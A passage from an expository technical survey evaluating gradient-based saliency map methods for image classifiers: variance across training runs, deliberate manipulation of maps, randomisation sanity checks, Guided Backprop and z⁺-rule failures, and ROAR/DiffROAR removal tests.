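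They then designed shifts to produce misleading maps. When they added a faint checkerboard to every image and adjusted the network's biases to compensate, the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps, even with a black baseline. When they used a shift based on a drawing of a cat, the Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients maps for a digit both showed a cat.

The fault in the cat example comes from the baseline. A pixel value of 0 meant black in the first encoding and white in the second, so Gradient × Input measured contributions relative to a different image in each. With Integrated Gradients, the maps agree if the user shifts the baseline by the same amount as the data. These results are a good reason to state the baseline, but they don't support the objection, because the plain gradient passed the test and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which does not need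 derivatives, failed it.

### Maps that differ between training runs

Retraining a network can change its saliency maps, even if nobody tampers with it. Training starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of an 18-layer ResNet on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Accuracy ranged only from 87.4% to 89.1%, but some of the maps had almost no overlap with the average map.

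The researchers divided the size of the average map by the size of the variation between runs. A ratio below 1 means the variation is larger than what the runs have in common.

| Method | Ratio of average map to variation |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 |
| Plain gradient | 0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad, applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 |
| LIME | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 2.36 |

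The plain gradient has a ratio of 0.59, so the variation is about 70% larger than the shared signal. Starting every run from the same weights reduced the variation but did not eliminate it, so the random order of the examples matters too. In smaller networks, the variation grew with depth and fell with width, and it was much lower without ReLUs and max-pooling.

The 30 networks have different weights and may rely on different features, in which case faithful maps should differ, so these numbers do not prove that gradient maps are mostly noise. Woerl and colleagues also say that the variation does not make any map wrong. They are concerned about researchers who train a network on, say, tissue samples and read its map as a discovery about the disease. For that purpose, they recommend averaging the maps of many networks. Averaging over 30 networks raises the ratio about 5.5 times, but the resulting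 map no longer describes any one network.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison by training pools of 100 networks that differed in only one source of randomness, plus pools in which all the sources varied. They compared maps only where two networks of similar accuracy predicted the same class. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the least agreement about the top features, while on images the source of randomness mattered less. This pattern held for gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. They caution that disagreement between maps is not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms.

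The danger is greatest with very little data. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to select features in a study of heat stress in corals. When only the random seed changed between runs, the selected features overlapped no more than randomly chosen ones would. Runs that shared starting weights but used different training samples agreed somewhat more. The study concludes that such feature lists cannot serve as biomarkers. With 13 samples, many different networks fit the data, so a saliency map of one network reveals little about coral even if it describes that network perfectly.

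### Models and images altered to change the map

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that someone can deliberately alter a network to produce misleading maps. They continued training three ImageNet classifiers with an extra loss term that favored a chosen false map. The new maps highlighted the border of the picture, for example, even for images outside the training set. Top-1 accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. They also hid an income classifier's reliance on race and sex.

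Heo and colleagues deleted pixels to test whether the extra training had also changed which pixels the networks relied on, which would make the new maps accurate. For one altered network, the original map still identified the pixels that mattered, while the new map did worse than a random ranking. This showed that the network still relied on the pixels in the original map and that the new map was wrong.

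In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) changed the image rather than the network. They altered a photograph of a dog, too slightly for a person to notice, until its saliency map matched that of a cat while the output stayed nearly constant. This worked for six methods, including Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. They attribute the effect to the curvature of the surface formed by inputs with the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a small step changes the gradient's direction a lot. Replacing the ReLUs with smoother units when computing the map largely restored the original map, and SmoothGrad had a similar effect.

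Defenders of gradients reply that other explanations are no safer. Both studies also fooled layer-wise relevance propagation, but this is weak evidence because one version of that method equals Gradient × Input in ReLU networks. The example with x1 = 2·x2 is stronger evidence. Adding 5·(x1 − 2·x2) to the "dog" logit changes the occlusion scores at (2, 1) from (4, −3) to (14, −13), because blanking one pixel produces an unrealistic image, and an attacker can choose how the network responds to such images.

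So avoiding gradients does not by itself protect against manipulation. A critic of gradient maps needs some other reason to prefer the alternatives, though this doesn't show that gradient maps are trustworthy. Some methods are also harder to fool than others. Heo and colleagues could fool SmoothGrad convincingly only by reducing a network's accuracy, measured over its top five guesses, by about 10%.

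### Training for steadier gradients

Another reply is to train networks whose gradients are harder to disturb. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tested adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly even when they have been changed slightly to mislead it. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones on three image sets, and added a third version that blurs the values in an early layer.

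Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them steadier when the researchers added noise to the image. Blurring made them steadier still. But a second measure, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits, got worse:

| Image set | Accuracy: ordinary, adversarial, with blurring | Map change relative to logit change (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9%, 79.9%, 80.3% | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 |
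| CIFAR-10 | 90.9%, 80.5%, 80.8% | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 |
| Imagenette | 96.3%, 70.8%, 66.6% | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 |

The second measure is a ratio, so it can rise just because adversarial training makes the logits steadier. Blurring recovered much of the loss on two image sets and almost none on CIFAR-10. Using a median filter instead of the blur gave better results than ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette.

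The 65 students surveyed trusted the maps from the blurred networks most, but their ratings measure plausibility. Accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on two image sets and by nearly 30 on Imagenette. Such training also produces a different network, so it cannot help someone explain one already in use. It does not stop a developer from manipulating the maps either, since Heo and colleagues did so with the Grad-CAM maps of an adversarially trained network while keeping its accuracy and robustness.

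## Sanity checks: randomising the network and comparing the maps

Sanity checks test whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They randomise the network's weights or its training labels and compare the maps from before and after. A map that stays the same is suspicious. A map that changes while the prediction stays the same is also suspicious, but these checks don't look for that fault.

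The example network has last-layer weights 2 and −1, so its output at (2, 1) is 2·3 − 2 = 4. If we draw new random weights and get −1 and 2, the output becomes −3 + 2·2 = 1. The input gradient changes from (3, −3) to (0, 3), so saliency passes this small test. A map that stayed the same through every such change could not explain how any of the networks reached its output.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

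Adebayo and colleagues introduced two such tests in 2018. In the first, they replaced trained weights with small random numbers, beginning with the layer that produces the logits and working down until every layer was random. They call this cascading randomisation. They also randomised one layer at a time and kept the others trained, to help show which layers a map depends on.

The second test compares the maps of a network trained on the correct labels with those of a new network trained on shuffled labels. The new network was trained until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so it had to memorise the images, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. This test is harder to interpret because a network that memorises handwritten digits still has to read the strokes. A map that highlights the strokes in both networks is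 therefore not obviously wrong.

The main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 stages. They also used a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one, trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They compared the maps by eye and with four measures:

- the rank correlation of the absolute scores, which is high if two maps put the pixels in a similar order
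- the same rank correlation with the signs kept
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the direction of the edges in each part of a map

The measures were calibrated by comparing real maps with random noise. The average scores for plain gradients, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients were all within 0.005 of zero.

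### The results by method

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps stayed much the same after the upper layers were randomised.

Adebayo and colleagues first reported that Guided Backprop maps did not depend on the network's weights at all, but later corrected this. The maps do not depend on the weights of the higher layers, but randomising the lower layers does distort them. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug had kept the original maps identical. Even with the bug fixed, the map from a completely random network still looks a lot like the photograph.

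The correction narrows the finding, but the important part still holds. The last layers turn features into a score for "dog" or "cat", so a method that does not depend on them cannot explain why the network scored one higher than the other.

Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients fell between passing and failing. Randomisation preserved the outline of the object but scrambled the signs of the scores inside it. Whether that counts as a pass depends on how one compares the maps, which became the first dispute about the tests.

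### Outlines that come from the image

The dispute began with a workshop paper from the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It was harsher than the later study, concluding that random networks produce maps similar to those of trained networks, both by eye and by rank correlation. Even plain gradient maps seemed surprisingly stable when the researchers randomised the middle layers of Inception v3.

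In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended their own method, Integrated Gradients, against this criticism. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero whatever the network's weights are, so the maps of any two networks agree on most of the image. These shared zeros greatly raise the rank correlation. Even two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half their entries are set to zero in the same places.

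They repeated the test on 50 MNIST images:

| How they compared the Integrated Gradients maps | Correlation after randomising the network |
|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute scores, only pixels that are not black | About 0.4 |
| Signed scores, all pixels | About 0 |

The remaining 0.4 also comes from the image. Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's brightness, so bright pixels tend to get large scores even if the gradient is random. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied images by random numbers, the products had an average correlation of 0.424.

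They added that this does not make any method trustworthy. They tested one method on one data set, but the same arithmetic applies to any method that multiplies by the input. The full 2018 study reported rank correlations both with and without signs.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect by leaving the multiplication out. On an Inception network, this roughly halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation, and the maps looked random from the third stage onwards. They also tested BERT, a language model, after training it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its maps changed at the first stage of randomisation, with or without the multiplication. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, which has no outline to preserve. Adding up the scores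 in each list also lets positive and negative values cancel. They used about ten examples each for the image and text measurements.

A pixel equal to the baseline contributes nothing in either the trained or the random network, so a correct measure of contribution has to leave it dark in both. The surviving outline is therefore not really an error in Integrated Gradients or Gradient × Input, but it can mislead readers. Someone who sees a bright 8 may conclude that the network recognised the 8, when the shape came from the image and the network determined only the signs and sizes of the scores. Rescaling each map to full brightness also hides the sizes. In the MNIST test, the scores added up to almost zero once the network was random, but the rescaled maps did not show this.

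### Resemblance to an edge detector

An edge detector has no trained weights and uses no labels, so its output cannot change in either test. Yet its output resembles Guided Backprop's maps. When Adebayo and colleagues blanked out everything in a photograph except the edges, Guided Backprop's map looked much the same as before.

They also showed how a convolutional network can make even the plain gradient act like an edge detector. Suppose a network adds up ReLU(right pixel − left pixel − 1) over all neighbouring pairs in a row of pixels, and the row is 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5. Only the middle pair gives a positive value, so the output is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. The gradient is (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0), which is nonzero only at the two pixels on either side of the edge.

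A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so in a network with one such layer, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby gates are open. The pattern of open gates is constant across a uniform area, and so is the gradient, but the pattern changes at an edge.

The map of the six pixels is also correct, because this network responds only to edges. A map's resemblance to the output of an edge detector is therefore weak evidence against it. If we swap the two pixels in the filter, so that it responds to falling brightness instead, every gate closes and the gradient becomes zero everywhere, while an edge detector would still mark the same edge.

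### Why Guided Backprop redraws the image

Guided Backprop sends a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit was active and the signal is positive. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what this does in a random network with one layer of filters:

1. Each filter looks at a small patch of the image, and its response enters the logit with a random weight. Guided Backprop discards the filters with negative weights, which is about half of them. The choice of class affects only which half.
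2. It also discards the filters that did not respond to the patch.
3. It adds up the filters that are left. They point in random directions, but since they all responded to the patch, they all lean towards it. The parts they do not share cancel out, and the sum has the pattern of the patch.
4. The patches overlap, and together the sums redraw the image.

Suppose a patch of two pixels has the values (2, 1), and there are eight filters of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle starting from (1, 0). Four filters respond positively to the patch: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). The network contains two copies of each filter, one entering the logit with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1. The copies cancel, so the logit is 0 for every patch and the true gradient is (0, 0). Guided Backprop keeps only the copies with positive weights, which sum to (2.41, 1.00). This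 is close to the direction of the patch, although the network's output does not depend on its input. The map is the same for a second class with the signs of all the output weights reversed.

An ordinary backward pass keeps the negative weights, so in a random network the sum has no preferred direction and the map is noise. Nie and colleagues proved both results for large numbers of filters with normally distributed weights. They argue that adding max-pooling or more layers hardly changes how either method behaves.

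Small patches are essential, because an accurate copy needs more filters as the patch grows. For filters covering 3 by 3 colour pixels, thousands are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected layer treats the whole image as a single patch, and in the experiments 70,000 fully connected units copied a small image less accurately than 64 convolutional filters did. In the example network at the start, Guided Backprop responds to the new weights, changing from (4, −2) to (2, 2), because two hidden units are far too few for the averaging to work.

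The one difference training makes is that filters come to respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so patches without those patterns drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues found that Guided Backprop's maps were very similar to the output of a simple edge detector, except that Guided Backprop left out some of the background. They argue that VGG-16's convolutional layers do this filtering in nearly the same way for every class. Their argument for trained networks is less rigorous than the proof, because they infer similar maps from similar distributions of weights, but an experiment supports it. When they loaded the trained weights into the convolutional layers and left the fully connected layers random, the map was almost the same as for the fully trained network.

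They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly until VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient's map changed a great deal, while Guided Backprop's barely changed. This is good evidence against Guided Backprop but weaker evidence for the gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues changed gradient maps with equally small alterations without changing the prediction, so a big change in the map need not reflect the new label.

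### Rules that pass back only positive scores

Some methods related to Guided Backprop fail for a different reason. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation use what Sixt and colleagues call the z⁺ rule. This rule divides each unit's score among the units in the layer below in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Each layer therefore multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries.

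Repeated multiplication by such matrices makes different starting scores converge. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its score to the unit directly below and one third to the other. One class starts with the scores (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). After one layer, the scores are (0.667, 0.333) and (0.333, 0.667). After five, they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so a viewer could not tell the two maps apart.

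Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix as more matrices are multiplied, and a rank-one matrix of this kind sends every vector in the same direction. Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the researchers also measured the effect on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images for each. They started the backward calculation from pairs of random vectors and tracked the angle between them. With most of the modified rules, the vectors ended up almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

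DeepLIFT was an exception because it tracks positive and negative scores separately but lets them influence each other in every layer. When this mixing was removed, DeepLIFT converged too. The version of layer-wise relevance propagation that equals Gradient × Input in ReLU networks also keeps negative contributions, and it did not converge.

The theorem does not cover Guided Backprop, whose matrices contain negative entries. Sixt and colleagues treat its failure as a separate one and rely on the account by Nie and colleagues. In both failures, the methods discard negative signals during the backward pass. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a single explanation for both groups of methods, based on how closely the signals align with the input. It needs milder assumptions about the random weights than the 2018 proof, and it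 implies that the maps will change if new weights destroy this alignment.

These failures could go unnoticed for years because most pictures in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show one main object. A map that highlights the main object looks right if someone requested it for that object's class. The fault appears only when someone requests the map for another class.

### FullGrad and maps for different classes

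FullGrad appeared in 2019, after the original study, but others have since tested it by comparing maps for different classes. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) correlated the maps for VGG-16's most likely and least likely classes on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For Guided Backprop, the correlation was close to 1.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, applied this kind of test to FullGrad, using VGG-16 and photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. They added a pointing game on pictures containing several kinds of object, in which a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on an object of the class it is meant to explain. In a restricted version, they used the map for the network's top class to score all the objects in the picture. If that barely lowers the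 hit rate, the maps for different classes must be brightest in much the same place.

| Method | Correlation between maps for the most and least likely class | Hits, using each class's own map | Hits, using only the top class's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| FullGrad | 0.48 | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| Guided Backprop | 0.99 | 48.7% | 47.5% |

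Khakzar and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that FullGrad is not sensitive to the class. FullGrad does far worse than Grad-CAM, but about as well as the plain gradient on the correlation, and its hit rate drops by 7.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the gradient. They also note that gradient maps hardly vary with the class for many images, and that earlier studies disagree about this. The randomisation test counts more clearly against FullGrad, because its maps remained largely similar as the researchers randomised VGG-16 from the top layer down.

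They blame the absolute values that FullGrad takes before adding up its maps. To test this, they took absolute values at the same step in Grad-CAM, and the correlation between its maps for the two classes rose from 0.03 to 0.69. The example network shows how this can happen. FullGrad's terms at (2, 1) are 6, −3 and +1. For a second class whose logit is always the negative of the first class's, the terms are −6, 3 and −1, so taking absolute values makes the two lists identical.

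This may explain a more recent observation. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, trained VGG-16 to find surface defects on electrical parts. Their FullGrad maps for "defect" and "no defect" are nearly identical, while the two Grad-CAM maps are complementary, but they show only two sample images and report no measurement. They suggest that FullGrad draws on early layers, which do not yet separate the classes.

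In a network with only two classes, absolute values could produce the same result. Ordinary training pushes the weights of the two logits in opposite directions, so each logit is often close to the negative of the other. FullGrad's maps for the two classes would then be almost identical, whichever layers it used. Grad-CAM keeps only positive values, so its two maps would be complementary.

If the logits are mirror images, an identical unsigned map is correct, since the same pixels matter equally to both, but it doesn't show which class those pixels favour. FullGrad's original terms avoid this problem because they add up to the logit, so they cannot all stay the same when the logit changes, whether the cause is a new class or new weights.

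### Measuring whether two maps differ

The result of a randomisation test also depends on the similarity measure. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised only the last layer of their image classifier, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients maps fell almost to zero, which counts as a pass, but the maps were still considerably similar by SSIM, which makes them look doubtful.

Noise makes the problem worse. In the original study's calibration, pairs of random maps had a similarity close to zero, which is the ideal score on the test. A method can therefore score well because its maps are noisy rather than because they follow the network. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) made this criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* and showed that uninformative maps easily score well.

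They also objected to randomising from the top down. The lower layers stay trained at first, so a channel that was very active before is still very active, and it will probably have a strong influence on the output even through random weights. A faithful map should then keep some of its old appearance, so demanding a complete change is too strict. They concluded that the test should not be used to rank methods. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* also refers to evidence that many methods with modified backward passes are insensitive to changes in the weights but do well when researchers cover parts of the image.

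Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The first averages the maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the influence of speckle. The second randomises the whole network at once and checks whether the map becomes more complex, so it needs no similarity measure. It assumes that a random network produces a more disordered map than a trained one.

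The second repair avoids the bias towards noisy maps, but its assumption may not suit Guided Backprop. Nie and colleagues found that Guided Backprop reproduces every fine detail of a photograph when VGG-16 has random weights, but leaves out much of the background when the network is trained. Its map could therefore become more complex after randomisation for a reason unrelated to explaining the prediction.

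### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question the images rather than the measures. A good map for a trained network should highlight the digit in an MNIST image. Because the image contains nothing else, a random network may also respond mainly to the digit. Similar maps would then result from the task rather than from a fault in the method.

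They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what a random network would respond to. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit and trained two networks on the same images, one to name the digit and one to name the shape. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed, because their maps for the trained networks highlighted the relevant object and looked clearly different from those for the random networks.

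This refutes the claim that Guided Backprop maps never depend on what a network has learned, since one task on which the maps differ is enough to disprove it. It does not conflict with the narrower finding that the maps do not depend on the later layers. If the convolutional layers learn to filter out baboons, the baboon will disappear from a Guided Backprop map, as Nie and colleagues would expect. A stronger test would keep the convolutional layers fixed and change only the last layer, or compare maps for two classes within one network. Yona and Greenfeld did neither and judged the maps by eye.

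They conclude more broadly that a careful version of the test may be so easy to pass that it doesn't distinguish between methods. They suggest finding out which method works best for a given task instead of trying to rule methods out altogether.

### Passing is necessary but not sufficient

A useless method can pass all of these tests. Suppose someone uses a network's weights and the chosen class to seed a random number generator, and draws the resulting noise as a saliency map. Changing a single weight would change the entire map, but the map would contain no information about the prediction.

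Gradients are not noise of this kind, but the fact that they pass the test is less impressive than it looks. Woerl and colleagues found large differences between the gradient maps of networks with almost the same accuracy. Maps that vary this much will certainly change when someone randomises the network. The test would be more demanding if it also required similar maps from networks known to work in the same way.

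Failing the test is more informative than passing it, if the comparison is fair. A faithful method must be able to give different maps for networks that reach their outputs differently. Parts of the map can stay the same, because black pixels may contribute nothing in either network and mirror-image logits can depend equally on the same pixels. Neither reason explains why Guided Backprop drew a patch for a network whose output doesn't depend on its input.

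The results do not fit the objection that networks do not use gradients when they predict. Saliency (the plain gradient) and Guided Backprop both run a backward pass, but Saliency passes the sanity check and Guided Backprop fails it, so the backward pass cannot be the cause of the failure. Saliency passes because the gradient in a ReLU network equals the effective weights, which depend on the weights of every layer. The z⁺ rule fails even though it needs no derivatives and uses only the weights and activations of the forward pass, as the objection would seem to require.

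The tests do not refute the objection either. The plain gradient of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) changes when the weights change, but at x = 2 it still gives the function's only feature a score of zero.

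## Removal tests: deleting the highlighted pixels

A removal test deletes pixels in the order a saliency map ranks them and measures how the network's output changes. If the map is right about which pixels mattered, deleting the top-ranked ones should change the output more than deleting others. Removal tests therefore compare the map's ranking with the effects of real changes to the image, whereas sanity checks show only whether the map depends on the network.

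### Deletion and insertion curves

The usual deletion test has five steps:

1. Compute the saliency map and sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a fixed value, such as black or grey.
3. Run the network on the damaged image and record its output for the original class.
4. Delete the next few per cent and repeat until no pixels are left.
5. Plot the outputs against the share of pixels deleted and measure the area under the curve. A small area means that the output fell early.

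An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the score curve is better. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) subtract the deletion area from the insertion area and call the result faithfulness.

We can run both tests on the example network f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(2·x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (2, 1), using 0 for a deleted pixel:

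| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Area | Outputs during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 7, 4 | 4.5 |
| x2 first | 4, 7, 0 | 4.5 | 0, 0, 4 | 1 |

Ranking x1 first gives a combined score of 3.5, and ranking x2 first gives −3.5. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients both rank x1 first, so they get the same combined score even though their maps, (6, −3) and (20/3, −8/3), differ. The test uses only the order of the pixels, so it cannot check whether the sizes of the values in a map are right. Saliency with absolute values gives (3, 3), a tie, so its combined score depends on which pixel the program deletes first.

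A bigger problem is that a photograph full of grey dots is unlike anything the network saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), using a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images still contained most of the information a classifier needs, so the original network failed mainly because they were unlike its training images.

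A deletion curve therefore combines the effect of losing important pixels with the effect of giving the network an odd picture. Srinivas and Fleuret found this problem with VGG-16, where deleting the pixels highlighted by several saliency methods changed the output about as much as deleting random pixels. Random black dots create false edges all over the image, which can easily disrupt a network's predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret switched to deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should change the output as little as possible if the map is good.

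### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues dealt with the problem by retraining, in a test they named ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They computed a saliency map for every training and test image and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the damaged training images and measured its accuracy on the damaged test images. Lower accuracy counts in a method's favour because it suggests the method found the information the classifier needs. They built 540 damaged data sets and trained five networks for each condition.

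For comparison, they also ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. Neither ranking depends on the network, so any useful saliency method should beat both.

| Data set | Accuracy on clean images | Gap between the best and worst of the three basic methods after 90% removal |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.68% | 3.62 points |
| Food 101 | 84.54% | 5.17 points |
| Birdsnap | 66.65% | 4.22 points |

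The three basic methods (plain gradients, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients) all did worse than the random ranking on every data set and at every removal level, and they fell further behind as more pixels were removed. None of them beat the edge detector either, although they had appeared to work when the network was not retrained.

Classic SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, also did worse than random. When Hooker and colleagues applied it to plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, it did worse than a single map. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps. Both did far better than random on all three data sets, whichever basic method they started from.

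Suppose one pixel's gradients on two noisy copies of an image are 5 and −5, and another's are 1 and 1. Classic SmoothGrad gives the first pixel a score of 0 and the second 1, SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 25 and 1, and VarGrad gives them 25 and 0. Both variants give high scores to pixels that strongly affect the output in either direction, whereas opposite effects cancel in the classic version. Hooker and colleagues also tried squaring a single map without averaging, which did slightly better than random. Squaring doesn't change the order of positive scores, so part of the original failure probably came from ranking large negative scores last.

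SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared run the same backward passes on the same kind of noisy images, yet SmoothGrad does worse than random and SmoothGrad-Squared does far better. The difference must come from how each method processes the gradients afterwards. The objection that gradients are unfaithful because networks do not use them to predict applies equally to both methods, so it does not explain this difference.

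Hooker and colleagues did not test FullGrad, but Srinivas and Fleuret did in 2019, running ROAR on CIFAR-100 with a nine-layer network. Deleting the pixels FullGrad highlighted lowered accuracy more than deleting those highlighted by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM or even SmoothGrad-Squared, which had been one of the best methods on this test. In their other test, on ImageNet photographs, deleting FullGrad's lowest-ranked pixels changed the output less than deleting those of Grad-CAM, plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Some of this advantage may arise because FullGrad highlights broad patches, so deleting its low-ranked pixels blacks out whole areas and creates few false edges. That cannot be the full explanation, because Grad-CAM's maps are even broader and did worse.

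### What retraining measures

ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the deleted pixels. They support the argument with artificial data in which only four of 16 features carry information about the answer. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, deleting features in this order quickly damaged a linear model, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held up until 75% of the features had been deleted and only the informative ones were left to remove.

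But the original model may have relied on the 12 uninformative features. The formula for the data adds one shared source of noise to all 16 features, so a linear model can use the uninformative ones to subtract that noise from the others. In a simpler case, x1 is a signal plus noise, x2 is the same noise, and a model computes x1 − x2 to recover the signal. On its own, x2 contains no information about the signal, but deleting it ruins the prediction, so a faithful map of this model has to highlight it. In the artificial data, a retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features without the other 12.

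ROAR therefore measures which pixels any network of that design needs, whereas a faithful map shows which pixels one particular network used. These pixels differ most when the image contains redundant information. Suppose a photograph shows a dog's face and tail, and the original network used only the face. A network retrained with the face deleted can use the tail instead, so accuracy stays high even though the map correctly highlighted the face.

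### DiffROAR and feature leakage

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, changed the comparison. Their score, DiffROAR, uses two retrained networks:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%

A random ranking scores 0 on average. A negative score means that the low-ranked pixels are more useful for classification than the high-ranked ones. The study ranked pixels by the absolute size of the input gradient, so negative gradients cannot explain a poor result. It compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones.

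| Images | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two hidden layers | About the same as random | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

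The scores were negative on the two sets of photographs because a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. Three other designs, DenseNet-121, Inception v3 and VGG11, scored about −5, 2 and 1 points on CIFAR-10 at k = 20%, compared with roughly 15 after adversarial training. Replacing the deleted pixels with random noise instead of zeros made no difference.

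Shah and colleagues recognised that DiffROAR, like ROAR, assumes that retrained networks learn the same features as the original. They therefore built a data set called BlockMNIST in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Either block is equally likely to be on top.

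Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of these images correctly. Blanking the block with the square almost never changed a prediction, yet the gradient maps of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. The maps of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. The map for one image also highlights places where other images in the data set have their useful features. To test the idea, they made a version of the data set in which the digit is always on top. The gradient maps of ordinary networks then highlighted the digit and not the square.

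The smallest example of leakage has two pixels. Suppose one is 1 or −1, depending on the class, the other is 0, and the network computes f = x1 + x2. At (1, 0) the gradient is (1, 1), although x2 added nothing to the output. Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, where the signal can appear in any block from the first half of the input. If training converges, it reaches a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. One such classifier has gradients of equal size in every block that could contain the signal and zero gradients in the other blocks. A real network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

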